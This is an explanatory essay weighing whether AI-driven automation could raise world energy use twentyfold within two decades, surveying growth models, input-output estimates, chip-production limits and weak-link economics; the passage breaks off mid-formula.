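# Would AI-driven growth raise energy use twentyfold within two decades?

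## What a twentyfold rise in energy use would mean

Economists and AI researchers use "explosive growth" to mean growth in gross world product (GWP) of 30% or more in a year. GWP is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, and it has recently grown by about 3% a year. People take explosive growth seriously because artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to full automation, in which AI and robots could do every production task, physical and mental, at no higher cost than a human worker. Factories could then produce workers as well as goods, so the slow growth of the human workforce would no longer hold the economy back.

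According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on how fast an automated economy could expand, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best, while people closer to AI development tend to imagine something much more radical.

World energy use is a concrete way to test this disagreement. Everything physical needs energy, and energy use is easier to measure accurately than GWP. A twentyfold rise within twenty years would also be too large to mistake for ordinary progress.

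### How much energy the world uses

Primary energy is energy as people first capture it from nature, in forms such as coal, oil, gas, sunlight and uranium, before losses in conversion. The world used 600 exajoules of it in 2025, according to the annual *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) from the Energy Institute, a professional body. One exajoule is a billion billion joules, about the heat in 40 million tonnes of hard coal. Using 600 exajoules in a year means an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Twenty times as much would be 12,000 exajoules a year, or 380 terawatts.

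The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts the total for the same year higher, at 655 exajoules, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Much of the 9% gap probably comes from firewood and similar fuels, since the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded energy. A gap of this size makes little difference when testing whether energy use would rise twentyfold.

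How statisticians count solar power makes a bigger difference. For coal, they count all the heat in the fuel, although an average fuel-burning power station turns only 41% of it into electricity. For solar panels and wind turbines, they count only the electricity produced. So 12,000 exajoules of solar electricity would do the work of about 29,000 exajoules of coal burned in power stations, and a world that ran on solar panels could be doing far more than twenty times today's work by the time the official total had risen twentyfold. Until 2025 the Energy Institute used a different method, which credited solar and wind with the fossil fuel they would have replaced. Forecasts of the total, and bets on it, therefore need to specify the method in advance.

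The United States has about 4% of the world's people and uses 15.6% of its energy, so if everyone used energy as Americans do, the world total would be a little under four times what it is now. Poor countries catching up with the United States would therefore not be enough to raise energy use twentyfold. The remaining factor of five would have to come from people living much more lavishly than Americans do, or from machines that use most of their energy to make more machines.

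### The arithmetic

A twentyfold rise over twenty years means energy use doubles every 4.6 years, growing 16.2% a year. In the first year the world would have to add 97 exajoules, compared with about 10 in 2025. That is slightly more than the present supply of the United States. In the twentieth year the world would have to add nearly 1,700 exajoules, almost three times what it uses today.

Growth of 2% a year would raise energy use 1.5-fold over twenty years, and growth of 30% a year would raise it 190-fold. A twentyfold rise is therefore far above business as usual but well below the boldest forecasts. Energy use could rise twentyfold without growing by 30% in any single year.

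All this assumes that the fast growth starts now. If energy use stays flat until full automation arrives with *n* years left, it would then have to grow by 20^(1/*n*) − 1 a year to rise twentyfold within the two decades. Automation five years from now would leave fifteen years and require growth of 22% a year. Automation in ten years would require 35%, which is above the threshold for explosive growth, and automation in fifteen years would require 82%.

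So the answer depends heavily on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which nobody knows. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes one of the strongest cases for fast growth, but he acknowledges that AGI, by which he means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, might come in 2030 or in 2050. If it comes in 2050, AI will not cause a twentyfold rise in energy use by the mid-2040s, however fast an automated economy can grow.

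Growth would also speed up gradually. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation doubles about four years after AGI arrives and doubles again two years later. If each further doubling took between one and two years, which is roughly his range for a mature automated economy, electricity generation would reach twenty times its starting level eight to eleven years after AGI. Total energy use might not follow electricity exactly. But even on this fast schedule, AGI would have to arrive within about the next decade for energy use to rise twentyfold within twenty years.

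### Historical yardsticks

World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025 and by an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade, according to the Energy Institute. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 1.3%. For earlier periods, Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000* gives estimates for each decade, including firewood. Growth in that series was fastest in the 1950s and 1960s. The second-to-last row of the table combines this series with the IEA's total for 2025.

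| Period | Average growth a year | Rise over 20 years at that rate | Years to grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2025 | 1.4% | 1.3-fold | about 220 |
| 1950–1970 | 4.5% | 2.4-fold | about 68 |
| Last twentyfold rise, mid-1880s to 2025 | 2.2% | 1.5-fold | about 140 |
| Twentyfold in twenty years | 16.2% | 20-fold | 20 |

The date in the third row is uncertain because nineteenth-century figures for firewood are partly guesses based on population and climate. If we leave out firewood, the most recent twentyfold rise began in about 1908, which still makes it nearly 120 years long.

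Parts of the energy system have grown much faster than the whole. World oil use was rising by 7.8% a year before the price shock of 1973. Among the countries that the Energy Institute lists separately, Vietnam had the fastest growth over the past decade, at 6.6% a year. Solar generation rose by 30% in 2025, though solar still supplies less than 2% of the world's primary energy. A single source can grow faster than 16% a year from a small base, but the world total has not come near that rate in the two centuries for which estimates exist.

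### Why automation might change the growth rate

The case for a break with this record rests on a few ideas from growth theory. Output is what an economy makes. Capital is the equipment it has made for its own use, such as machines, buildings and computers. Labour is the work people do, and in models of automation it also includes the work of machines that can replace them.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard formula to connect the three:

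Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because there are no extra workers to run the new machines. With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, capital would have to grow more than 20,000-fold to raise output twentyfold. But if labour and capital both double, output doubles too.

The stock of machines can grow as fast as people are willing to save and invest, but the number of workers can't. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of the same paper, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy. Full automation would remove that limit, because an economy could reinvest its output in more machines and machine workers, which would produce more output to reinvest.

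How growth unfolds depends on returns to scale, which describe how much output rises when every input doubles. If output exactly doubles (constant returns), growth can continue at a steady percentage rate, and that rate may be high. If output more than doubles (increasing returns), growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. If output less than doubles (diminishing returns), growth slows.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that in models of this kind, growth eventually fades if returns are even slightly below constant, while output accelerates toward infinity if they are slightly above. On this view, forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from an assumption about one number.

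Erdil and Besiroglu partly answer this by pointing out that a bigger economy also does more research. Using earlier estimates for the US economy, they assume that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Output would then double even if doubling all the physical inputs raised it by only 60% on its own (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). That leaves a fair amount of room for diminishing returns, if the estimate for human researchers also holds for AI.

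A twentyfold rise is only four or five doublings, so it depends much less than endless growth does on returns being exactly constant. Suppose returns diminished mildly, so that doubling every input raised output by 87% instead of 100%. Without wear and tear, the growth rate would have fallen by only about 28% by the time output had risen twentyfold.

### Why energy is a better gauge than GWP

Statisticians need prices to add up steel, software and haircuts, and full automation would drastically change relative prices. Suppose an economy spends half its money on machines and half on haircuts. If it then makes a hundred times as many machines, at a hundredth of the price each, while the number and price of haircuts stay the same, output rises about 50-fold at the old prices but roughly doubles at the new ones. Both figures are correct, and a common compromise, their geometric mean, gives tenfold.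 People who argue over whether AI will bring "30% growth" may disagree partly about which prices to use.

Binder avoids GDP for this reason and instead measures physical output using input-output tables (official accounts of what each industry buys from every other). Erdil and Besiroglu keep to measured GWP but count growth as explosive only if GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any previous year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't qualify. The economist Bryan Caplan reprints a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if either GWP or world primary energy passes the 130% mark before 2043.

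Price changes don't affect measurements of energy use, but energy is also an imperfect measure of growth because economies learn to produce more with each unit of it. The Energy Institute estimates that energy demand rose sixfold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold. If that relation continued to hold, a twentyfold rise in energy use would accompany a rise in output of about eightyfold, or roughly 25% a year. The relation is not a law, and AI might change it in either direction. But it suggests that a twentyfold rise in energy use is a harder test than it looks, because the economy could grow enormously without meeting it.

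### Possible, likely, and likely by when

A claim about AI and growth can be about what is possible, what would probably happen after full automation, or when it would happen. Whether a twentyfold rise in energy use is possible depends on whether there are enough sunlight and minerals, and whether machines can build more machines quickly enough. Epoch AI thinks energy use could expand 1,000-fold, but room to grow doesn't determine how fast growth will be. What would probably happen after full automation depends on investors, governments and voters as well as on engineering. Predicting a date also requires a forecast of when automation will arrive.

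People easily confuse these claims. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems a fair description of what a calculation of maximum growth rates can show. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even, which is compatible with little happening in the next twenty years.

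The probabilities also multiply. For illustration, someone might see a 40% chance of full automation within ten years and, if it happens, a 50% chance that energy use reaches twenty times today's level in the following ten years. That route to a twentyfold rise would then have a 20% chance. This person could reasonably think that full automation is as likely as not to cause an industrial explosion, and still bet against one by the mid-2040s.

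Binder and others who expect fast growth argue that a fully automated economy could double its physical output every year or two, which would raise energy use more than twentyfold within about a decade of automation. Economists such as Jones and Tonetti argue that production depends on many linked tasks, so the tasks that are hardest to automate or speed up would limit total output however cheap everything else became. Others accept that output might grow very fast but expect much of the growth to come from better services, software and efficiency, so energy use would grow far more slowly.

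## The case that an automated economy could double every year or two

The case for growth this fast starts from the supply of human workers, a limit that full automation would remove. Building many more factories today would achieve little because there would be too few workers to run them. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. If machines could do the work, it would make sense to put far more of the economy's output into building factories.

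### The simplest model

Economists write the simplest version of this idea as

Y = A × K

Here Y is a year's output and K is the stock of capital, which now includes robots and computers in place of workers. A is output per unit of capital. If a share *s* of output goes into new capital and a fraction *d* of the old capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at *s* × A − *d* a year.

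Suppose a year's output is worth 60% of the capital stock, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. An economy that reinvested all its output would grow by 55% a year. If it reinvested only a fifth, roughly today's share, it would grow by 7% a year, less than half the rate needed for a twentyfold rise in twenty years. With these numbers, automation brings explosive growth only if people also reinvest much more than they do now.

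This formula assumes constant returns, an assumption Sam Hammond challenges in the Foundation for American Innovation's critique of such models. In the more general version, Y = A × K^β, returns are constant only if β is exactly 1.

People usually expect β to be close to 1 because doubling all the inputs should double output. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that one could set up identical copies of everything that already exists. This argument is weaker for a copper mine than for a factory, since a second mine may have to use poorer ore. Once Erdil and Besiroglu allow for the extra research that a bigger economy would do, they find that growth would speed up even with β as low as 0.68. Hammond doubts this, because he expects the return on extra research to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Neither side can settle this with data, because nobody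 has seen the number of researchers grow a thousandfold.

A twentyfold rise within two decades of automation doesn't depend much on who is right, though, because even steeply diminishing returns would allow it. Suppose extra research adds nothing and capital at first grows fast enough to double in a year. Ignoring wear, output would grow twentyfold in 4.3 years if β were 1, 5.7 years if it were 0.9, and about 14 years if it were 0.68.

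Growth could also become very fast before automation was complete. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which machines gradually take over tasks from people. In the long run, output per person grows at

g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of income that goes to capital, which rises with automation. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.4% when α is 0.3 and almost 17% when α is 0.94. But the formula also implies that growth should have been rising ever since the industrial revolution, as machines took over one task after another. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that US growth was instead fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Something offset the effect of automation in the past, and it might do so again.

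### Measuring the growth rate from industry data

The simple model can give almost any growth rate, depending on the value of A. Binder's essay series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, replaces this guess with government statistics. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the US input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 sectors.
2. Add the machines, buildings and vehicles that each sector needs for every dollar of yearly output. Binder also includes public infrastructure such as roads and water systems.
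3. Allow for wear. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value in a year, and buildings lose 2–4%.
4. Turn everything that is left over into new capital, and find the mix of industries that grows fastest.

The answer is the economy's self-reproduction rate: the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. In symbols, the calculation solves

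x = (M + D + gC) x

where x lists the output of every sector. M contains the goods that each sector uses up, D the goods that replace worn-out capital, and C the capital that each sector needs. Only one growth rate g allows every sector to have a positive output.

An economy with two goods, energy and machines, is small enough to solve by hand. Producing a unit of energy each year uses up 0.1 units of energy and requires 2 machines. Producing a machine each year uses up 0.3 units of energy and requires 0.5 machines. Each year 5% of machines wear out.

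Suppose this economy makes 90 machines a year. The machine factories need 27 units of energy and the energy industry itself uses 3, so it has to produce 30. Producing the energy requires 60 machines and producing the new machines requires 45, for a total of 105. About 5 of these wear out each year, leaving 85 of the 90 new machines to expand the economy. Dividing 85 by 105 gives a growth rate of 0.81 a year.

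New machines start making more machines straight away, so a growth rate of 0.81 a year multiplies the economy by about 2.2 in a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or about ten months.

If each unit of energy requires 4 machines instead of 2, the economy needs 165 machines to make the same 90, and its growth rate falls to 0.50, which means it doubles every 17 months. Energy that needs a lot of equipment slows the growth of the whole economy. Binder finds a similar effect in the real data, where switching the whole economy to solar panels with four hours of battery storage lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.45.

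If labour were free, the real US economy could grow at 0.61 a year with factories keeping their present hours, and at 0.85 with round-the-clock staffing and normal pauses for maintenance. Less detailed tables give similar rates for rich countries: 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France.

An economy growing this fast would produce a very different mix of goods and services from today's. Construction would rise from about 5% of output to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. The growth would come from mines, factories, power stations and building sites, so AI would not need to replace doctors or babysitters.

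Input-output tables have worked well on easier problems. Binder says that Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was off by only a couple of percentage points. But that forecast covered five years of fairly ordinary growth. The method also assumes that doubling every input doubles every industry's output, so Hammond's objection still applies. The method makes the objection easier to check, though, because one can ask which industries' costs would rise and by how much.

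### What robots and computing would cost

The economy would have to spend part of its output on making robots and computers. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000. Such robots now typically cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers make them in small numbers, and their parts resemble those of a car. Tesla is aiming for a price below $20,000. A robot that worked nearly all the time and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would do $260,000 worth of work in a year, so at $30,000 it would pay for itself in six weeks.

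For computing, Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. The plausible range runs from a hundredth of that figure to a hundred times it. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times the central figure and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Since a server can run all 8,760 hours in a year and people work only about 2,000, one server could replace more than a hundred workers at the central figure.

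Paying for robots and computing lowers the annual growth rate only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 at present working hours and from 0.85 to 0.79 if work runs around the clock. If both cost ten times as much, the rates fall to 0.33 and 0.46, but the economy would still double in about two years or less. The effect is limited because even workers that cost nothing would need buildings and machines, which make up most of what the economy has to produce to grow. The tenfold case also covers cheap robots that work at a tenth of the expected speed, as long as their computing costs don't rise more than tenfold.

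Erdil and Besiroglu get fast growth from a model that treats the economy as a whole. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest. They estimate the cost at $15,000 for computing alone, so reinvesting 20% would be enough. If capital wore out very quickly, at about 30% a year, it would take 40%. But their estimate leaves out robot bodies, and if these raised the cost to $150,000, the economy would have to reinvest everything.

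That result is close to Binder's pessimistic case, in which robots and computing cost roughly $100,000 for each manual worker they replace and full reinvestment gives a growth rate of 0.33 a year. The two models give different results when AI workers are cheap. At $15,000 a worker and with full reinvestment, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a rate of 1.5 a year, because it assumes an economy can keep adding cheap workers in place of machines. Binder assumes fixed production methods, which rule out this substitution, so his estimate is more cautious.

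### Delays and consumption

Construction time also slows growth. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. Materials in a half-finished building produce nothing, which substantially slows an economy that could otherwise double in ten months. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, they wait on average about half the building time, so a six-month delay corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build.

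Consumption matters more than construction delays. Binder uses a standard model of saving in which the best growth rate for consumers is

(r − ρ) / η

Here r is the self-reproduction rate, ρ measures how much consumers discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results correspond to a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. Estimates of η mostly range from 1 to 2.

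The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds each cost to the ones above it. The last column shows how long a twentyfold rise would take with round-the-clock operation.

| Included in the model | Growth rate, present hours | Growth rate, round the clock | Years to grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.8 |
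| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 9.4 |

A twentyfold rise over twenty years needs a growth rate of 0.15 on this scale, so Binder's estimates would still allow it if they were too high by a factor of two. If only ten years were left after automation, the economy would need a rate of 0.30, and the rate in the table's bottom row would barely be enough. The table also assumes that the economy already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and converting today's economy to that mix would take several more years.

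Growth therefore depends heavily on how much people choose to reinvest. At a self-reproduction rate of 0.59, growing at 0.15 a year would mean putting about a quarter of output into expansion, after replacing worn-out capital. That is well above today's share, but not outlandish if investments in robots paid for themselves within months.

Hammond doubts that reinvestment on a huge scale could last. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, he argues, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse and the economy would end up with the equivalent of China's empty cities. A commenter on Binder's essay similarly asked who would be buying a car every other day. This is a good reason to doubt that an economy would reinvest everything, but it is a weaker objection to partial reinvestment. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months,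 according to Binder, and so would its supply of consumer goods and services.

### Why different production methods might be faster

These estimates assume that robots would make everything just as Americans did in 2017. In the third part of the series, Binder lets production methods change, using only current or past technology. The central estimate is then a self-reproduction rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months if it reinvested everything.

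Binder is most confident about the savings from removing people. A mining company without human workers doesn't need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. Cutting such costs raises the growth rate from between 0.6 and 0.7 a year to 0.88 with construction delays included.

Better management could raise output a little. The best tenth of US manufacturing plants produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, but Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of this gap.

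Cheaper, less durable equipment could raise growth further. At today's interest rates it makes sense to build a machine that lasts thirty years, but if the economy doubled every year, it would be thousands or millions of times bigger for most of that machine's life. A cheap machine that wore out sooner would be a better investment. Factories could also use more robot workers and less specialised machinery, since Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replaced. With all these changes, the growth rate reaches about 1.3 to 1.4.

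Some of the production methods that would let an automated economy grow fastest may be old ones. The rate at which the US economy could reproduce itself with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers saved on wages by installing more machinery. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment is a poor investment when labour is expensive, but a good one when robots are cheap. Binder lets the model choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that are similar enough to compare. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a rate of 1.7 to 1.8.

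These figures are much less reliable than the original estimates. Economists have measured how firms switch between workers and machinery when wages change slightly, not when they fall by more than 90%, and Binder warns against taking that part of the calculation too seriously. The faster estimates also make no new allowance for resource depletion.

Construction delays become harder to overcome as growth speeds up. If capital takes T years to enter service, the growth rate g satisfies

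g = A × e^(−gT)

because the capital entering service today comes from the smaller economy of T years ago. With a delay of six months and no wear, capital that produces its own value in a year gives a growth rate of 0.70. Making it twice as productive raises the rate to only 1.13.

Raising the growth rate from 0.59 to 1.3 a year would shorten a twentyfold rise in energy use by less than three years. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about when AI will be able to run an industrial economy.

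### Estimates from robots and from falling computer prices

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, bases its argument on how long it would take to double the number of robots. It describes three stages of growth. AI would first direct human workers, then run factories in which robots build more robots, and finally control very small machines that could copy themselves in days or weeks.

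Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold. They combine a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. This looks too optimistic. In the usual formula for output, doubling labour without adding machines raises output by only about 60%. The tripling also looks too high, because Binder's work on plants implies that better management would raise an average plant's output by less than 20%.

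Davidson and Hadshar base one estimate for robot factories on US manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. This suggests that factories could reproduce their own value in about two years. The researchers shorten this to a year or less because AI could manage factories better and run them day and night.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but rapid growth would require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Allowing for both this expense and cheaper AI labour brings the estimate back to about a year. For the real world, however, which is less simple than this scenario, they suggest an initial doubling time of "a few years".

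They expect growth to accelerate from there. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, so the number of robots might double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. They base their shortest doubling time, days or weeks, on biology: fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. The comparison suggests that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but not that an economy that has to build steelworks could grow as fast. A twentyfold rise in energy use would not require growth nearly that fast.

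*The Industrial Explosion* credits Binder with helping to suggest the factory method, so its agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems. In a discussion of the forum version, a co-author acknowledged that the analysis assumes people reinvest all output and consume none, and that reinvesting only today's 20% would make each doubling take five times as long. A one-year doubling time would become five years, and output would grow 16-fold in two decades, just short of twentyfold.

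A much older estimate comes from the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Hanson assumed diminishing returns and still found that machine intelligence could raise growth from 4.3% to 45% a year. World output would then double every 18 months. Once machines can replace people, growth in the model is

(a + 0.27p) / 0.23

where a is the yearly improvement in general technology, which Hanson set at 1%, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. A halving every two years makes p about 0.35, which gives the 45%.

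This result depends almost entirely on falling computer prices. If prices halved every four years instead, the formula would give 25% growth, and if they stopped falling, it would give about 4%. Binder instead assumes constant returns and no technological progress. The two reach similar growth rates for different reasons, so Hanson's result is not a check on Binder's data. Hanson also ignores wear and assumes that new machines appear instantly.

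### Could chip production keep up?

In Binder's model, the economy can make as many computer chips as it needs. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, so even a large increase in their cost has little effect. Commenters on the essay argued that cutting-edge chips could still be the main bottleneck, because their production is complex and has long lead times. One suggested that the bottleneck might appear at the fourth doubling of production rather than the first.

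In a reply posted as djbinder, Binder argued that chip production is a small enough part of the economy that building more capacity could make up for its long lead times. But he conceded that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the model's larger sectors. He also accepted that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as a human brain, although he expected costs to fall quickly.

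How quickly automation could spread depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace each worker. The United States has about 165 million workers. At Carlsmith's central estimate, replacing all of them would take roughly ten million AI chips, or 1.3 million servers. At the top of his range, it would take a billion chips. Ten million looks manageable, but a billion would require the chip industry to expand enormously before automation could spread very far.

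Chips are already scarce. C.C. Wei, the chief executive of the chipmaker TSMC, told investors that his customers' customers see its chips, rather than electricity, as the bottleneck, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

An engineer at a Samsung chip factory makes the most detailed case against rapid expansion, in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The engineer estimates that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip production from 14% a year to only 17–18% over the following two or three years. A new factory takes two to four years to build. The machines that print the finest circuits come from a single company, ASML, and take 12 to 18 months to deliver. A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps, and engineers have to process real wafers repeatedly to find the causes of defects.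 Humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything inside these factories except maintenance and repairs.

This is good evidence that chip production would not double in the first year after AGI, but weaker evidence about later years. The engineer describes the estimate as a guess, and it doesn't account for the possibility that robots could also build and staff new factories for ASML's suppliers. Even growth of 17–18% a year would raise chip production more than twentyfold in twenty years. Slow chip production could therefore rule out an economy that doubles every year but still allow a twentyfold rise in energy use, if the faster growth began soon.

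Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify a shortage of skilled people as the main limit over the next decade. They think chip factories are unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. Full automation would by definition remove a shortage of skilled people, though it might arrive later if the shortage slowed AI development. Even 10^36 operations would be enough, at Carlsmith's central estimate, to run about 30 trillion human-level minds for a year.

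### Could AI run any machine?

All these growth rates assume that AI can operate whatever machines the economy needs. Binder argues that AI capable of every remote job could do this, because remote work already includes tasks that require real-time control and spatial reasoning. Capable hardware has long existed. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks that have no sense of touch.

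These examples are convincing evidence that simple hardware can do skilled work under human control, but weaker evidence about cost and speed, since people have mostly used remote-controlled machines where nobody could work directly. AI would also need to be reliable. The Samsung engineer points out that a robot that confused two similar seals while repairing a chipmaking machine could cause enormous losses, so factories would test robots for months before trusting them.

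Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than office work, partly because collecting data about physical tasks is expensive. They also think it would take years to produce millions of humanoid robots even after someone had perfected the design. Binder's growth rates would apply only after these steps, so a forecast that applied them from the date AI can do office work would be too early.

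## The case that tasks machines cannot do would hold growth back

Economists who expect slow growth mostly accept that AI will keep getting better, but they argue that the tasks that still need people would hold growth back. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) list work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

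They call such tasks "weak links". Each is a bottleneck task, which limits total output because other tasks cannot replace it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. The model is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

### Baumol's cost disease

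An older version of the argument comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that a string quartet still needs four musicians, however productive factories become. Orchestras have to raise musicians' pay roughly in line with factory wages, or the musicians will find other jobs. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

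Tasks that machines cannot do slow economic growth when people are reluctant to swap services for goods. Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on care, and factories then produce 100 times as much while the amount of care stays the same. The effect on prices depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. If it is 0.5, goods become 10,000 times cheaper relative to care and fall from 50% of spending to 1%. If factories then raised production by another 50% in a year, they would add only about half a percentage point to economic growth.

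Something like this happened to farming, whose share of economic output in today's rich countries fell from about half to a couple of per cent. It may also be happening to computing. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that its user is not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

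### What happens if 95% of tasks become free

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the tasks within production. If every task is equally important, their formula for output is

Y = (average of y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is how much of each task the economy performs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = average of 1/y

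If the economy can perform a task without limit, 1/y is zero for that task, so only the scarce tasks matter.

Suppose people at first do every task, with each y equal to 1, so output is also 1. Machines then make 95% of the tasks free and unlimited. If the workers on the remaining tasks carry on as before and nobody joins them, 1/Y is 0.05 and output rises 20-fold. If everyone whose task has become free moves to the remaining tasks and does them equally well, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many workers and output rises 400-fold.

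An elasticity of zero means production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one steering wheel. Making 95% of the tasks free would then raise output only if workers moved to the remaining 5%. The table shows the greatest possible rise in output at several elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay where they are | All workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
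| 0 | 1-fold (no rise) | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Whether workers can move to the tasks machines cannot do matters at least as much as the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, if all workers move, output can rise twentyfold while people still do 12% of the tasks. If none move, machines have to take over 99.9% of the tasks for output to rise that much.

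These are limits on the level of output. An economy could approach them very quickly, but it would then grow only as fast as the number of workers and their skill at the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti use the version in which nobody moves to estimate what AI might add to US GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. Making all cognitive work free and unlimited would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5, but by just under 20% if σ is 0.3.

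That last figure looks too low as a forecast, because it is calculated as if all the displaced office workers stayed idle. If they took up the remaining human work and were equally good at it, the same formula would give a rise of nearly 50%, even without any new machines. A more recent calculation by Jones, which Conversable Economist reports, gives a rise of 19% from replacing half of all economic inputs. In this formula, that result corresponds to an elasticity of only 0.2, while an elasticity of 0.5 would give a rise of 100%.

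The elasticity between tasks, σ, is difficult to measure directly. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms can replace workers with equipment, which typically find values around 0.5. They argue that σ should be lower, because those studies include cases in which firms automate a task, while σ applies to a fixed set of automated tasks. They also find that the share of US income going to computers and related equipment rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have ended up larger. This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for past computers, but weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job, since older computers could take over only some of the steps.

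### What past automation did for growth

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to work out how much automation has contributed to US growth. They use official productivity statistics for private businesses and farming since 1950, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software since 1987. These statistics don't show which tasks machines have taken over, so the economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took over each one. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private businesses in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

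In the model, the switch from worker to machine adds nothing to productivity when it happens, because a firm switches at the point where the two cost the same. The benefit comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Productivity growth, meaning the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain, is

base growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

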